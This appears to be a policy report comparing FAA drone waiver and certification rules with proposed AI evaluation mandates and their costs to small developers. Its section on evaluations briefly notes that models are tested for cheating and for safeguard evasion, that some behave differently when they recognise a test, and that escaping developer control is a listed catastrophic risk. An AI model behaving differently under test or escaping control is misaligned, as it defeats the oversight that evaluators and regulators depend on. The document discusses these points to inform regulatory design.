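In 2018, Aviation Today reported that the FAA had approved only 16 per cent of the waiver applications it had reviewed that year. *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, also found a high refusal rate. Approval rates rose only slightly over the next three years.

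| Period | Applications | Approved | Refused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of 2018 | 11,345 | 16% | At least three-quarters | Aviation Today |
| Up to the 2018 audit | Not given | Not given | 73% | DOT OIG |
| October 2018 to September 2021 | 17,098 | 20% | 63% | GAO |

In the last period, applicants withdrew or cancelled another 16 per cent of requests. Without those, the approval rate was about 25 per cent.

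The early figures are only a rough guide because they don't fit together well. Sixteen per cent of 11,345 is about 1,800 approvals in part of one year, but a trade association counted only 1,960 waivers in the rule's first two years, according to Carey's *FAA Grants Nearly 2,000 Waivers For Small Drone Operations*. General Aviation News' *FAA grants nearly 2,000 waivers for drones* (2018) reports that nearly 92 per cent of those waivers were for night flying, while Aviation Today reports that night requests failed more often than average. Both could be true of a single set of applications only if more than 92 per cent of all requests were for night flying.

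In 2018, the FAA rejected nearly 8,000 waiver applications for incomplete information and only 800 for a weak safety case. It approved more than half of the about 3,300 applications that it did not reject as incomplete. According to the FAA's *Waiver Trend Analysis*, many applications were no more than two sentences long. Kevin Morris, an FAA safety inspector, gave the example of an applicant who promises to fly below the treetops. Trees differ in height, so the reviewer needs a figure in feet. Reviewers judge only what the application contains and don't negotiate, so an operator who asks for more than it needs may get nothing.

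Most of these applicants didn't fail an expensive test. A sole trader can state a height in feet as easily as an oil company can. But a firm that has applied before knows how much detail the reviewers want, and a firm with money can hire someone with that experience.

### Whether size or experience helped

None of the audits gives approval rates by firm size. The public list, the FAA's *Part 107 Waivers Issued*, names each holder and the rule the FAA waived, but omits the holder's size and all the applicants the FAA refused. When GAO asked for data on individual applications, officials replied that this would be very challenging and require a lot of coding.

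Some indirect evidence suggests that experience helped. Rupprecht Law, a drone lawyer's website, attributes a rise in approvals for flights over people to better parachutes, clearer standards and applicants hiring aviation professionals. The lawyer stands to gain when applicants seek professional help, and the site doesn't separate the effect of that help from the other two factors.

Nine of the 15 industry representatives GAO interviewed said the FAA had not made clear how to meet its requirements, and ten had received conflicting information or opinions from different FAA offices. One office told an applicant that its waiver would go through, and a different office later told it the opposite. Another company complained that the FAA would judge whether a safety measure was good enough only after the company had proposed it. This trial and error made it hard to justify spending more on drones.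 Small companies may give up after the first failed attempt because they are less able than large ones to absorb several.

GAO chose these representatives partly because they had taken part in FAA pilot programmes and advisory committees, so they probably knew the agency better than the average applicant. If they found the process confusing, newcomers probably did too. But the representatives had an interest in easier approvals, and GAO did not interview a random sample.

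In its defence, the FAA said it was still working out what to require for new kinds of flight. Industry had not yet agreed on a standard for equipment that detects other aircraft. Officials also said the law limits how far they can standardise waivers, which are by nature exceptions. An FAA advisory committee suggested publishing standard scenarios, which would pair common low-risk flights with safety measures the agency already accepts. Stern's results for heart devices suggest this could help newcomers, since reviews of those devices became shorter after the FDA published its criteria.

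By August 2025 the FAA had added a video and a list of guiding questions for applicants, according to GAO's later update. But in March 2026 it still wasn't analysing its waiver decisions for lessons. Those thousands of decisions could show first-time applicants what works, but at present that knowledge stays mostly with the firms that received them.

The FAA rarely checked on operators after granting them waivers. The inspector general found in 2018 that few drone operators had been inspected. The audit also warned that slow reviews could lead more operators to fly without permission. Operators who wait for approval then lose business to those who don't, and the review does nothing to make the unapproved flights safer. According to Unmanned Aerial's *OIG Audits FAA on Drone Waivers, Calls for Eight Actions*, the FAA agreed to draw up a basic risk profile of small commercial operators, but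 set a deadline of January 2024.

### How night flying became routine

Under the 2016 rule, a photographer who wanted to film a building after dark was supposed to apply 90 days ahead. The application had to explain, among other things, what lights the drone would carry and how far away people could see them. According to the trade association's figures, the FAA granted about 1,800 night waivers in the first two years. Close to 200 of the waivers of all kinds granted in that time went to emergency services.

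In February 2019 the FAA proposed to allow night flights without a waiver. It received more than 900 comments, according to FAA's *Operations Over People General Overview*, and published the final rule, FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021), in January 2021. Pilots can now fly at night without applying if they pass an updated knowledge test or complete new training, and if their drone has a flashing light that other pilots can see from at least three miles away. The FAA cancelled all existing night waivers on 17 May 2021, nearly five years after the original rule appeared.

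The change let newcomers fly at night after taking a short course and fitting a light, where before they had to file an application that would probably fail. Operators who already had a night waiver lost any advantage it had given them over competitors without one. Moving a medical device to a lower class has a similar effect, but this change went further than a move from Class III to Class II, because no official reviews the flight beforehand.

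It is unknown how many new businesses the night rule attracted. GAO's count of waiver requests ends in September 2021, four months after the cancellation, so it doesn't show how far applications fell. The commercial fleet grew faster than the FAA had expected. In 2022 the agency forecast 858,000 commercial drones by 2026, but in 2025 it expected more than a million by the end of 2025, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). Cheaper drones and growing demand could explain this growth even if the night rule had no effect.

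The safety evidence is just as thin. None of the audits or FAA documents cited here compares night accidents before and after the change. FAA officials told GAO that they had based the new rule on lessons from earlier waivers, but they couldn't produce documents showing which lessons. Years of night flights under waivers gave the agency a chance to notice serious problems before it opened night flying to everyone. But with so few inspections, it may have learned less than it could have.

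### Flying beyond the pilot's sight

A general rule has been harder to write for BVLOS flights than for night flights. A bright light deals with much of the danger of flying at night, but no cheap device lets a drone avoid every other aircraft. Most BVLOS waivers rely on a receiver that picks up the locations aircraft broadcast. Gliders, crop dusters and some helicopters may not broadcast theirs. Cameras, microphones and ground radar can help to find them, but extra equipment can make a drone heavier, which creates other risks.

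The number of BVLOS waivers has risen quickly. *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) reports that the inspector general counted 190 by October 2024, held by 134 operators ranging from public universities to energy companies. GAO put the total at over 1,000 by December 2025. If both counted the same thing, the FAA granted more than four times as many waivers in those 14 months as in the previous eight years. The FAA began using AI to process waivers during that period, but some of the increase may reflect different counting methods. GAO's total includes waivers held by individuals as well as companies and public safety bodies, so the process doesn't exclude small operators altogether.

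The inspector general's 2025 report also contains much larger figures. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* gives them as 1,229 approvals for BVLOS operations in 2020 and 26,870 in 2023. These figures cover air-carrier certificates and exemptions as well as waivers. There were only 190 waivers by late 2024, so the approval figures clearly don't measure how many firms had permission.

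Permission to fly a drone out of sight is also worth less if the operator still has to pay people to watch the sky. The FAA tests advanced flights through a programme called BEYOND, in which state, local and tribal bodies work with drone companies. Its participants made more than 44,000 flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), but fewer than 763 of them, about 2 per cent, had no visual observer on the ground. If one observer can cover two miles, inspecting a ten-mile pipeline takes five observers, whose wages could easily cancel out the drone's savings. The true share of flights without observers may be somewhat higher, because the FAA's data recorded observers on one operator's flights that the operator said had none.

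Two participants accounted for 95 per cent of BEYOND's BVLOS flights, so most of the programme's flight data came from a narrow set of operations. The inspector general recommended that the FAA find a way to bring in new participants. The 95 per cent figure doesn't measure any company's market share, because the participants are mainly public bodies.

### Air-carrier certificates for deliveries

A company that wants to deliver other people's goods by drone, for payment and beyond the pilot's sight, needs an air-carrier certificate rather than a waiver. The FAA issues these certificates under rules written for airlines and charter companies with crews on board. The applicant goes through a five-phase certification process and requests exemptions from requirements that make no sense for a drone, such as carrying flight manuals on the aircraft.

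By September 2022 the FAA had received 48 requests for drone air-carrier certificates and had certified four companies.

| Company | Backing | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Wing | Alphabet | April 2019, extended that October |
| UPS Flight Forward | United Parcel Service | September 2019 |
| Amazon | None needed | August 2020 |
| Zipline | Independent start-up | June 2022 |

The number of holders had reached six by the time of the inspector general's 2025 report. FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) puts the number at seven, without naming them. The average processing time fell from 2.5 years to between six and eight months. A start-up spending $1 million a month would have needed $30 million to operate through the old wait, and now needs $6 to $8 million.

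The first three certificates went to companies backed by some of the world's largest corporations. This fits Stern's suggestion that firms with little money let others go first, and later applicants did get faster decisions. But four companies are too few to prove a pattern, and a delivery network needs depots, aircraft and customers whatever the regulator requires. It is also unknown how many of the other 44 requests came from small firms, or how many of those firms gave up.

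The low number of delivery companies is not typical of everyone who needs special permission from the FAA. The agency counted more than 2,000 agricultural drone operators in its 2026 strategy, and McNabb reports that its exemptions for farm work covered 38 drone models by April 2024. A farmer or crop-spraying contractor can buy a model that the FAA has already examined. Drones over fields also endanger fewer people than drones over suburbs.

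### The proposed rule for routine flights

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). It would cover drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load and fly no higher than 400 feet (Roberson, Inman and Yepez 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). Smaller or lower-risk operations would need a permit, while larger ones would need a certificate. Certificates would last longer but require stricter reporting (News/Media Alliance, *FAA Releases Drone Rulemaking*).

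*Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a system in which the FAA would approve the organisation operating the drones instead of the individual pilot. Pilots would no longer need the traditional certificate, and the operator would be responsible for training them. The operator would also have to employ operations supervisors, who oversee safety, and flight coordinators, who monitor individual flights. Once approved, the operator could fly in many places without applying each time.

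Commercial UAV News' *The Structural Shift Reshaping Commercial and Public Safety Drone Operations* argues that the proposal would favour large, well-funded companies by raising fixed costs for staff, record-keeping, equipment and data services. These costs could push small operators out of the market or into working for larger platforms.

This is a forecast, and the article gives no cost figures. It also suggests that small operators could reduce the burden by forming cooperatives or buying services from specialist data providers, whom the FAA would regulate under a companion rule. Whether that helps depends on what the providers charge. Small operators could also face higher drone prices, because the proposal would accept foreign models only from countries that have an agreement with the United States. According to CSIS, critics call this a backdoor ban on widely used Chinese drones such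 as DJI's.

The FAA argues that individual waivers are themselves a barrier. In its 2026 strategy, it says that investment thrives with less bureaucracy and that a general rule would give companies a reason to invest in American drones instead of going abroad. The waiver record supports part of this argument. A small firm that has to apply again for each new kind of job, with no clear standard to meet, can't easily promise a customer that it will be able to fly. For that firm, one permit could be cheaper than a series of waivers. A firm that needs only a single waiver for one quiet site might be worse off, especially if the FAA stopped granting waivers once the new rule applied.

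Large companies had some influence on the proposal, since Amazon and Wing sat on the committee whose 70 recommendations formed its basis. But according to GAO, the committee also included universities, privacy groups and representatives of state, local and tribal interests, so membership alone is weak evidence that the companies shaped the rule to keep others out.

The main safety dispute concerns aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Under the proposal, a drone would have to detect them only in the controlled airspace around busier airports or over the most densely populated areas. In many other places, the pilot of such an aircraft would have to give way to the drone. CSIS objects that the number of people on the ground is a poor guide to the risk of a midair collision, since crop dusters fly low over empty fields. Requiring every drone to detect every aircraft would be safer for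 those pilots but would add another fixed cost for small drone operators.

The FAA reopened public comments on this question in January 2026. The final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July and was still there on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

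## AI evaluation mandates and the dispute over who gains from them

An evaluation mandate legally requires an AI model to be tested for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, usually before release. The FAA has ruled on drone waivers for ten years, but no American agency yet runs a legal approval system for AI models. The European Union and three US states have passed laws on the most capable models, and members of Congress have put forward three major bills. The state laws mostly require developers to publish how they handle risk. The bills would also let officials keep a model off the market, as the FDA can with a medical device.

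### What an evaluation involves

Before a model is released, testers evaluate what it can do, how it tends to behave and whether its safeguards work. To measure hacking ability, they can put the model in a simulated company network and count how often it breaks in. To assess whether it could help someone make biological weapons, they may compare how far untrained people get with and without its help. They test behaviour with tasks that are easier to finish by cheating, and safeguards by trying to trick the model into answering requests it should refuse.

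The developer's own staff do most of this work, since they have the model before anyone else. Outside evaluators and government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), may repeat some tests or add others. The developer can then strengthen the safeguards, offer the model only to approved customers or hold it back.

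Testers learn more from a bad result than from a good one. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it clearly has the ability. If it fails, it might still have succeeded with better instructions or more computing time, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Some of the test methods needed for OpenAI's proposed federal law also do not exist yet, as the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in its critique of the proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

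### What the laws and bills require

A publication mandate requires a developer to post its safety framework (a written plan for measuring and limiting severe risks) and often its test results. An audit mandate requires the developer to have an outsider check its work. An approval mandate bars the developer from releasing a model until someone approves it. Some proposals don't require approval but let the government block a release.

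The table shows where each measure stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Whom it covers | Publish | Outside check | Approval or power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Yes | Not required | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large developers, above $500 million in revenue | Yes | Not required | No |
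| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yearly audit from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Strictest duties for models presumed risky above 10^25 operations, whatever the firm's size | Partly; most documents go to regulators | Testing required; a voluntary code adds outside evaluators | No approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
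| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill, not law | July text: over 10^26 operations, with tests of revenue and AI spending | Yes | Independent organisations | Power to block |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced 3 December | Advanced models | Not given | Independent organisations | Approval required |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | Yes | Government evaluators inside companies | Power to block |
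| White House accord | Voluntary, signed 29 September | Six companies | Not given | Outside auditor by 31 December | No |

The three state laws are all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). They differ mainly in their reporting deadlines and audit requirements. A covered developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Only Illinois requires an outside audit, and it was the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

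*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three federal bills would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations. MONITOR, from Senator Adam Schiff, is a licensing system. FRONTIER, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. SAFE AI would have government staff test models even before a company uses them internally, and would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Its emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of its other provisions would take 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the proposal a floor that states may build on. None of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws.

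The FRONTIER bill of July would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which supported it. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock judged an earlier version, the Great American AI Act, to be the best federal safety framework yet proposed. He still thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state laws.

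Under the voluntary accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled everything the auditors should check.

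Officials are already holding AI models back without waiting for a statute. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), an advocacy group, writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it does not specify. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think MONITOR would in effect turn this practice into law. To assess a mandate fairly, we should therefore compare it with the current informal review as well as with no review. Newcomers can't prepare for unpublished criteria, and the makers of heart devices got faster reviews after the FDA wrote its criteria down.

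Proposals to require approval for AI models predate the current bills. OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA), stated that new requirements should not bar new entrants. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing of frontier AI by the Department of Energy before release, as Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

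### Who crosses the thresholds

A coverage threshold is the level of revenue, computing power or capability above which a rule applies. Several of these measures count the operations, or individual calculations, used to train a model. The limit of 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, is hard to interpret without knowing how much that amount of training costs.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might average 40 per cent of that in training. One chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million hours, to reach 10^26 operations. At 2 dollars an hour, that would cost roughly 140 million dollars. Reaching the European limit of 10^25 would cost roughly 14 million. Newer chips do the same work for less, while failed experiments and salaries raise the cost, so both figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

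A start-up without very rich investors is unlikely to reach the higher limit now. But if the price of a computing operation fell by 30 per cent a year, the same training run would cost less than 25 million dollars after five years. A fixed computing threshold can therefore come to cover much smaller firms without any change in the law.

Revenue thresholds protect small firms more directly. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the Great American AI Act would have covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. In California and New York, revenue only determines which developers count as large. A firm with no revenue that trains a sufficiently powerful model in California therefore still has some duties, but not the heavier ones.

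A firm with low revenue isn't always small. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a well-funded laboratory that had no revenue and that the federal draft would not have covered. The draft had lighter duties for smaller developers, such as reporting incidents within 15 days, but the post's author thought that in practice nearly every developer would be either large or exempt.

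A follow-up post, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, describes how the July version of FRONTIER added a threshold of $1 billion in AI spending. A laboratory's research spending is a better guide than its sales to what it may soon build. A spending threshold also lets a firm sell a great deal of ordinary software without coming under the strictest rules.

### What compliance might cost

Few published estimates of the compliance work exist, and they cover only parts of it. In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute used several language models to estimate the paperwork for an early version of the RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or about $160,000 to $420,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. They are weak evidence because language models produced them before any company had followed the law, but roughly one full-time employee's work is plausible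 for a duty to publish.

Running automated tests can also be cheap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 tests on nine models for about $40,000, or less than $2 a test. These tests covered ordinary skills such as coding and customer service. A serious test of whether a model can help someone develop biological weapons costs far more, because it needs specialists, secure facilities and sometimes human volunteers.

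The next table gives a rough estimate of the yearly cost of full evaluation and an outside audit. The inputs are invented but plausible, and each employee is assumed to cost $500,000.

| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, reports and incident response | 1 person, $0.5 million | 4 people, $2 million |
| Evaluation staff | 2 people, $1 million | 20 people, $10 million |
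| Computing for tests | $0.1 million | $3 million |
| Outside evaluators and audit | $0.4 million | $5 million |
| Total | $2 million | $20 million |
| Share of a $140 million training run | 1.4% | 14% |
| Share of $50 million in revenue | 4% | 40% |
| Share of $500 million in revenue | 0.4% | 4% |
| Share of $50 billion in revenue | 0.004% | 0.04% |

The burden on the smallest firm covered depends greatly on where the revenue threshold is set. A firm that just reaches New York's $500 million threshold could afford even the high cost estimate, though the expense would be noticeable. The same programme could cripple a firm with $50 million in revenue, but such a firm would probably face costs nearer the low estimate because it has fewer models to test.

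These figures are total costs, not the extra cost of a mandate. A laboratory that already tests its models for its own reasons would save little if the law disappeared. Training costs also keep growing. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (*The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, 2024) projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and $20 million is 2 per cent of $1 billion.

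Delay could cost more than testing. Suppose a laboratory with no product spends $20 million a month. A four-week wait costs it about $18 million, nearly as much as the high estimate for a whole year of evaluation, and a three-month wait costs $60 million. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue may lose more in total, about $385 million in sales over four weeks if the new model would have raised its revenue by a tenth. But it can still sell its older models while it waits, whereas the laboratory has nothing to sell.

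A flat fine weighs most on small firms. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest developer the law classes as large and almost nothing for the biggest. A firm that cared only about money might prefer the fine to a $2 million testing programme. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill proposed much larger fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. At that minimum, a company with $50 million in revenue would owe a year's revenue after 50 days, while one with $50 billion would owe less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue after a full year.

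### The critics and their opponents

The investor Marc Andreessen set out the critics' case in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), warning that some AI executives would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups and Sacks had a long career as a technology investor, so both had business reasons to dislike such laws as well as reasons of principle.

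In a public statement that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The sponsors of FRONTIER later defended their bill in similar terms. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, argues that tying coverage to research spending spares smaller innovators. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, as saying that the bill covers only a "handful of companies".

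This answer works for a ten-person start-up, which will not train a model with 10^26 operations, but less well for the few rivals that could threaten the leaders, because a firm that catches up technically will cross the thresholds. It also depends on the exemption surviving. Schiff, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), welcomed the biggest companies' calls for regulation and wanted the law to require independent monitors at all companies. Taken literally, that would put the cost on small developers too, though MONITOR itself is about advanced models.

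A rule that exempts start-ups can still hurt them, because many build their products on a large laboratory's model. When officials delay that model, the start-ups have to wait too. But they benefit if the review catches a fault that would have reached their own users.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, object that their models might fail an evaluation that equally capable closed models pass. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can add a safeguard after release or shut the model off. An open-weight developer can't recall published copies, and users can strip out the safeguards, so a careful evaluator would judge the model without them. SAFE AI's liability for unintended actions could be hard on open-weight developers for the same reason, depending on how the final text treats changes that users make.

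The disadvantage to open-weight developers follows from a real difference in risk, so it is not evidence that someone designed the rule to exclude competitors. Open-weight developers are also not always small, since Meta has released some of the best-known open models. A rule against releasing dangerous weights could reduce competition and also prevent harm. The objection that testing only protects large firms would then be right about the effect on competition but wrong that this is the only effect.

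Supporters of regulation add that large laboratories often lobby for weaker rules. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety measures for the most expensive models. Their opposition is hard to explain if they expected strict rules to protect them from competition. Andreessen, a leading critic of the large companies' supposed capture strategy, agreed with them in this case, and his investment firm also opposed the bill.

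Some opponents of federal legislation fear that it would favour the big laboratories by weakening regulation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a statement that called the Great American AI Act a "giveaway to the AI industry" because it would block state rules and leave a few very rich companies freer than before. Andreessen, by contrast, thinks the big laboratories gain from strong regulation.

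No study has yet measured whether an AI law changed who enters the market. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. Counting laboratories would prove little anyway, because most firms already cannot afford the computing.

### What Anthropic asked for

A bill drafted by Anthropic offers some evidence of what a leading laboratory wants. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, after Anthropic had been showing it to congressional offices. A company that wanted to shut out rivals might be expected to ask for expensive tests, strictly licensed evaluators and a government with real power to refuse, while one that mainly wanted to protect its own freedom would ask for cheap tests and a weak government.

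According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft requires outside evaluators to assess developers and their models periodically. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it to the department.

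Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would set no minimum standard for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. That would be bad for safety, but it would also keep costs down for newcomers, so a firm trying to raise its rivals' costs would be unlikely to choose this arrangement.

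The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same harm figures to define catastrophic risk, but it refers to a foreseeable and material risk rather than an imminent one. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance each year of helping someone kill 5,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, but a court might well decide that the harm is not imminent.

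Under Anthropic's draft, a federal judge would decide whether to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to petition the judge, who would give no special weight to its views or the evaluator's. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the judge would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

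The draft is therefore much stronger evidence that laboratories lobby for weaker rules than that they want to exclude competitors. A small rival would face modest costs and little risk of a government veto under the draft. The largest developers would gain most from the weak veto, since they have the most revenue to lose when officials hold back a model.

Some of the draft's other provisions fit the claim less well. Hashim says its rules on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research are better than FRONTIER's. Good security is expensive, and a requirement to protect model weights could conflict with publishing them. Whether that would hurt open-weight developers would depend on the exemptions.

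Anthropic's spokesperson described the draft's proposals as sensible policies that the company had argued for since June. Anthony Cimino, who heads its federal affairs team, said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law, and that some newer ideas, including its chief executive's proposals on the pace of AI development, were not ready for legal drafting. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and rejects this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He accepts that a company may open negotiations with less than its ideal bill, but he thinks these terms were too weak even for a compromise.

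Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company agreed to revise the draft, and Cimino admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". One draft from one company can't show what every laboratory wants. Anthropic also had a particular reason to fear a strong veto because, as Hashim notes, the executive branch had already targeted it.

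### What research adds

A regulator can fall under an industry's influence without raising a barrier to entry. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about this danger. The experts worried mainly that companies' influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favour some goals too heavily. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a route to this influence, meaning that companies help decide which problems officials discuss. Thirteen named direct advocacy, and ten named influence over academic research.

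These are informed opinions from only 17 people, and they don't measure influence. The interviews also predate every state law described here. But the opinions fit what happened in October 2026, when a company supplied a ready-made text to legislators who needed one.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell ask whether approval would suit AI even if the regulator were honest and independent. They find several ways it fits poorly. A drug stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain a model and a customer can connect it to new tools. Regulators also know too little about the possible harms to say which experiments would reveal them. Responsibility is spread among the companies that train a model, adapt it and put it to use. They leave approval open as an option, but conclude that regulators would first have to learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better tests.

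The supply of competent testers is a more immediate problem. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that an approval requirement has force only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It counts roughly five frontier laboratories, few enough that a government team might test their models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. If each laboratory released four models a year and one team took six weeks per model, three teams could handle all 20. The number of models would grow quickly under SAFE AI, which also covers those that companies use only internally.

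Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, prefers private assessors. In a statement supporting FRONTIER, published by Capitol Releases, he argues that a competitive market of independent verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can, provided the verifiers are accountable for real-world outcomes. Europe's experience with medical device certifiers is a partial warning. Loose oversight let one of them certify faulty breast implants, and stricter oversight later left too few certifiers. A private market for AI evaluation could repeat either failure, depending on how strictly the government controls entry.

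## Design choices for AI evaluation mandates

Legislators have no direct evidence on how evaluation mandates affect competition in AI, so they have to rely on evidence from older fields, which varies considerably in quality.

| Case | Requirement | Effect on entry | Effect on safety | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars, California | Staged permits, with minimum test miles and a safety case since April 2026 | Many firms left, including large carmakers; few known exits trace to the permits | Regulator stopped cars that had shown faults; effect of entry tests unknown | Weak on entry, moderate on enforcement |
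| Self-driving cars, Texas and Arizona | Mostly self-certification | More large operators in Texas but few small ones; one dominant firm in Arizona | Unknown | Weak |
| US devices, Class III to II | Comparison with an existing device, usually without trials | First-time firms entered seven times as often | Injury reports rose, but use probably did too | Good on entry, weak on safety |
| US devices, Class II to I | No review before sale | More new firms filed patents, though this depends on the method | Injuries probably fell | Moderate |
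| First US device of its kind | Full approval with no precedent | 7.2 months of extra review | Not measured | Good on delay, weak on small firms |
| Stents, US and Europe | Large trials in the US only | 4 manufacturers in the US, 21 in Europe | Doctors learned which stents worked | Good, for one product |
| EU device law since 2021 | New certificates from scarce certifiers | Long waits; about half of surveyed makers dropped products | Not measured | Moderate on entry, none on safety |
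| US night drone flights | Waiver until 2021, then training and a light | Easier in principle, but nobody counted | Not measured | Weak |

The results on delay and entry are generally better than the results on safety. They are more useful for avoiding needless harm to small firms than for judging how much a particular test improves safety.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Doctors want proof that a stent works, so its maker has some reason to test it even without a mandate. If someone uses an AI model to plan a deadly attack, the victims will probably not be the developer's customers. Buyers will seldom pay extra to protect strangers, so the case for mandating AI evaluations is stronger than the case for mandating stent testing was. Self-driving cars are more comparable to AI models than stents are, because they can kill pedestrians.

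The worst AI failures may also be rare and very severe. California could let Cruise operate, see it fail and then withdraw its permit, because one car can hurt only a few people. A regulator can't wait for the first failure of a model that might help to kill thousands, which is a reason to test before release. But a clean record proves little, because a model that gets through a million conversations without a disaster could still cause one in every 333,000 conversations, by the same arithmetic that applies to test miles. Evaluators partly avoid this problem by checking whether the model has a dangerous ability at all.

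Frequent model updates weaken the case for approving one version at a time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Auditing how a company tests and monitors its models in general may be more useful.

Open weights strengthen the case for a check before release, because a developer can't recall copies that strangers have already downloaded.

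Liability is a weaker substitute for review for AI than it was for low-risk medical devices, because the damage could far exceed everything the developer owns. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York laws also give victims no right to sue under them, although they may have other grounds to sue. Both points favour review before release, or compulsory insurance.

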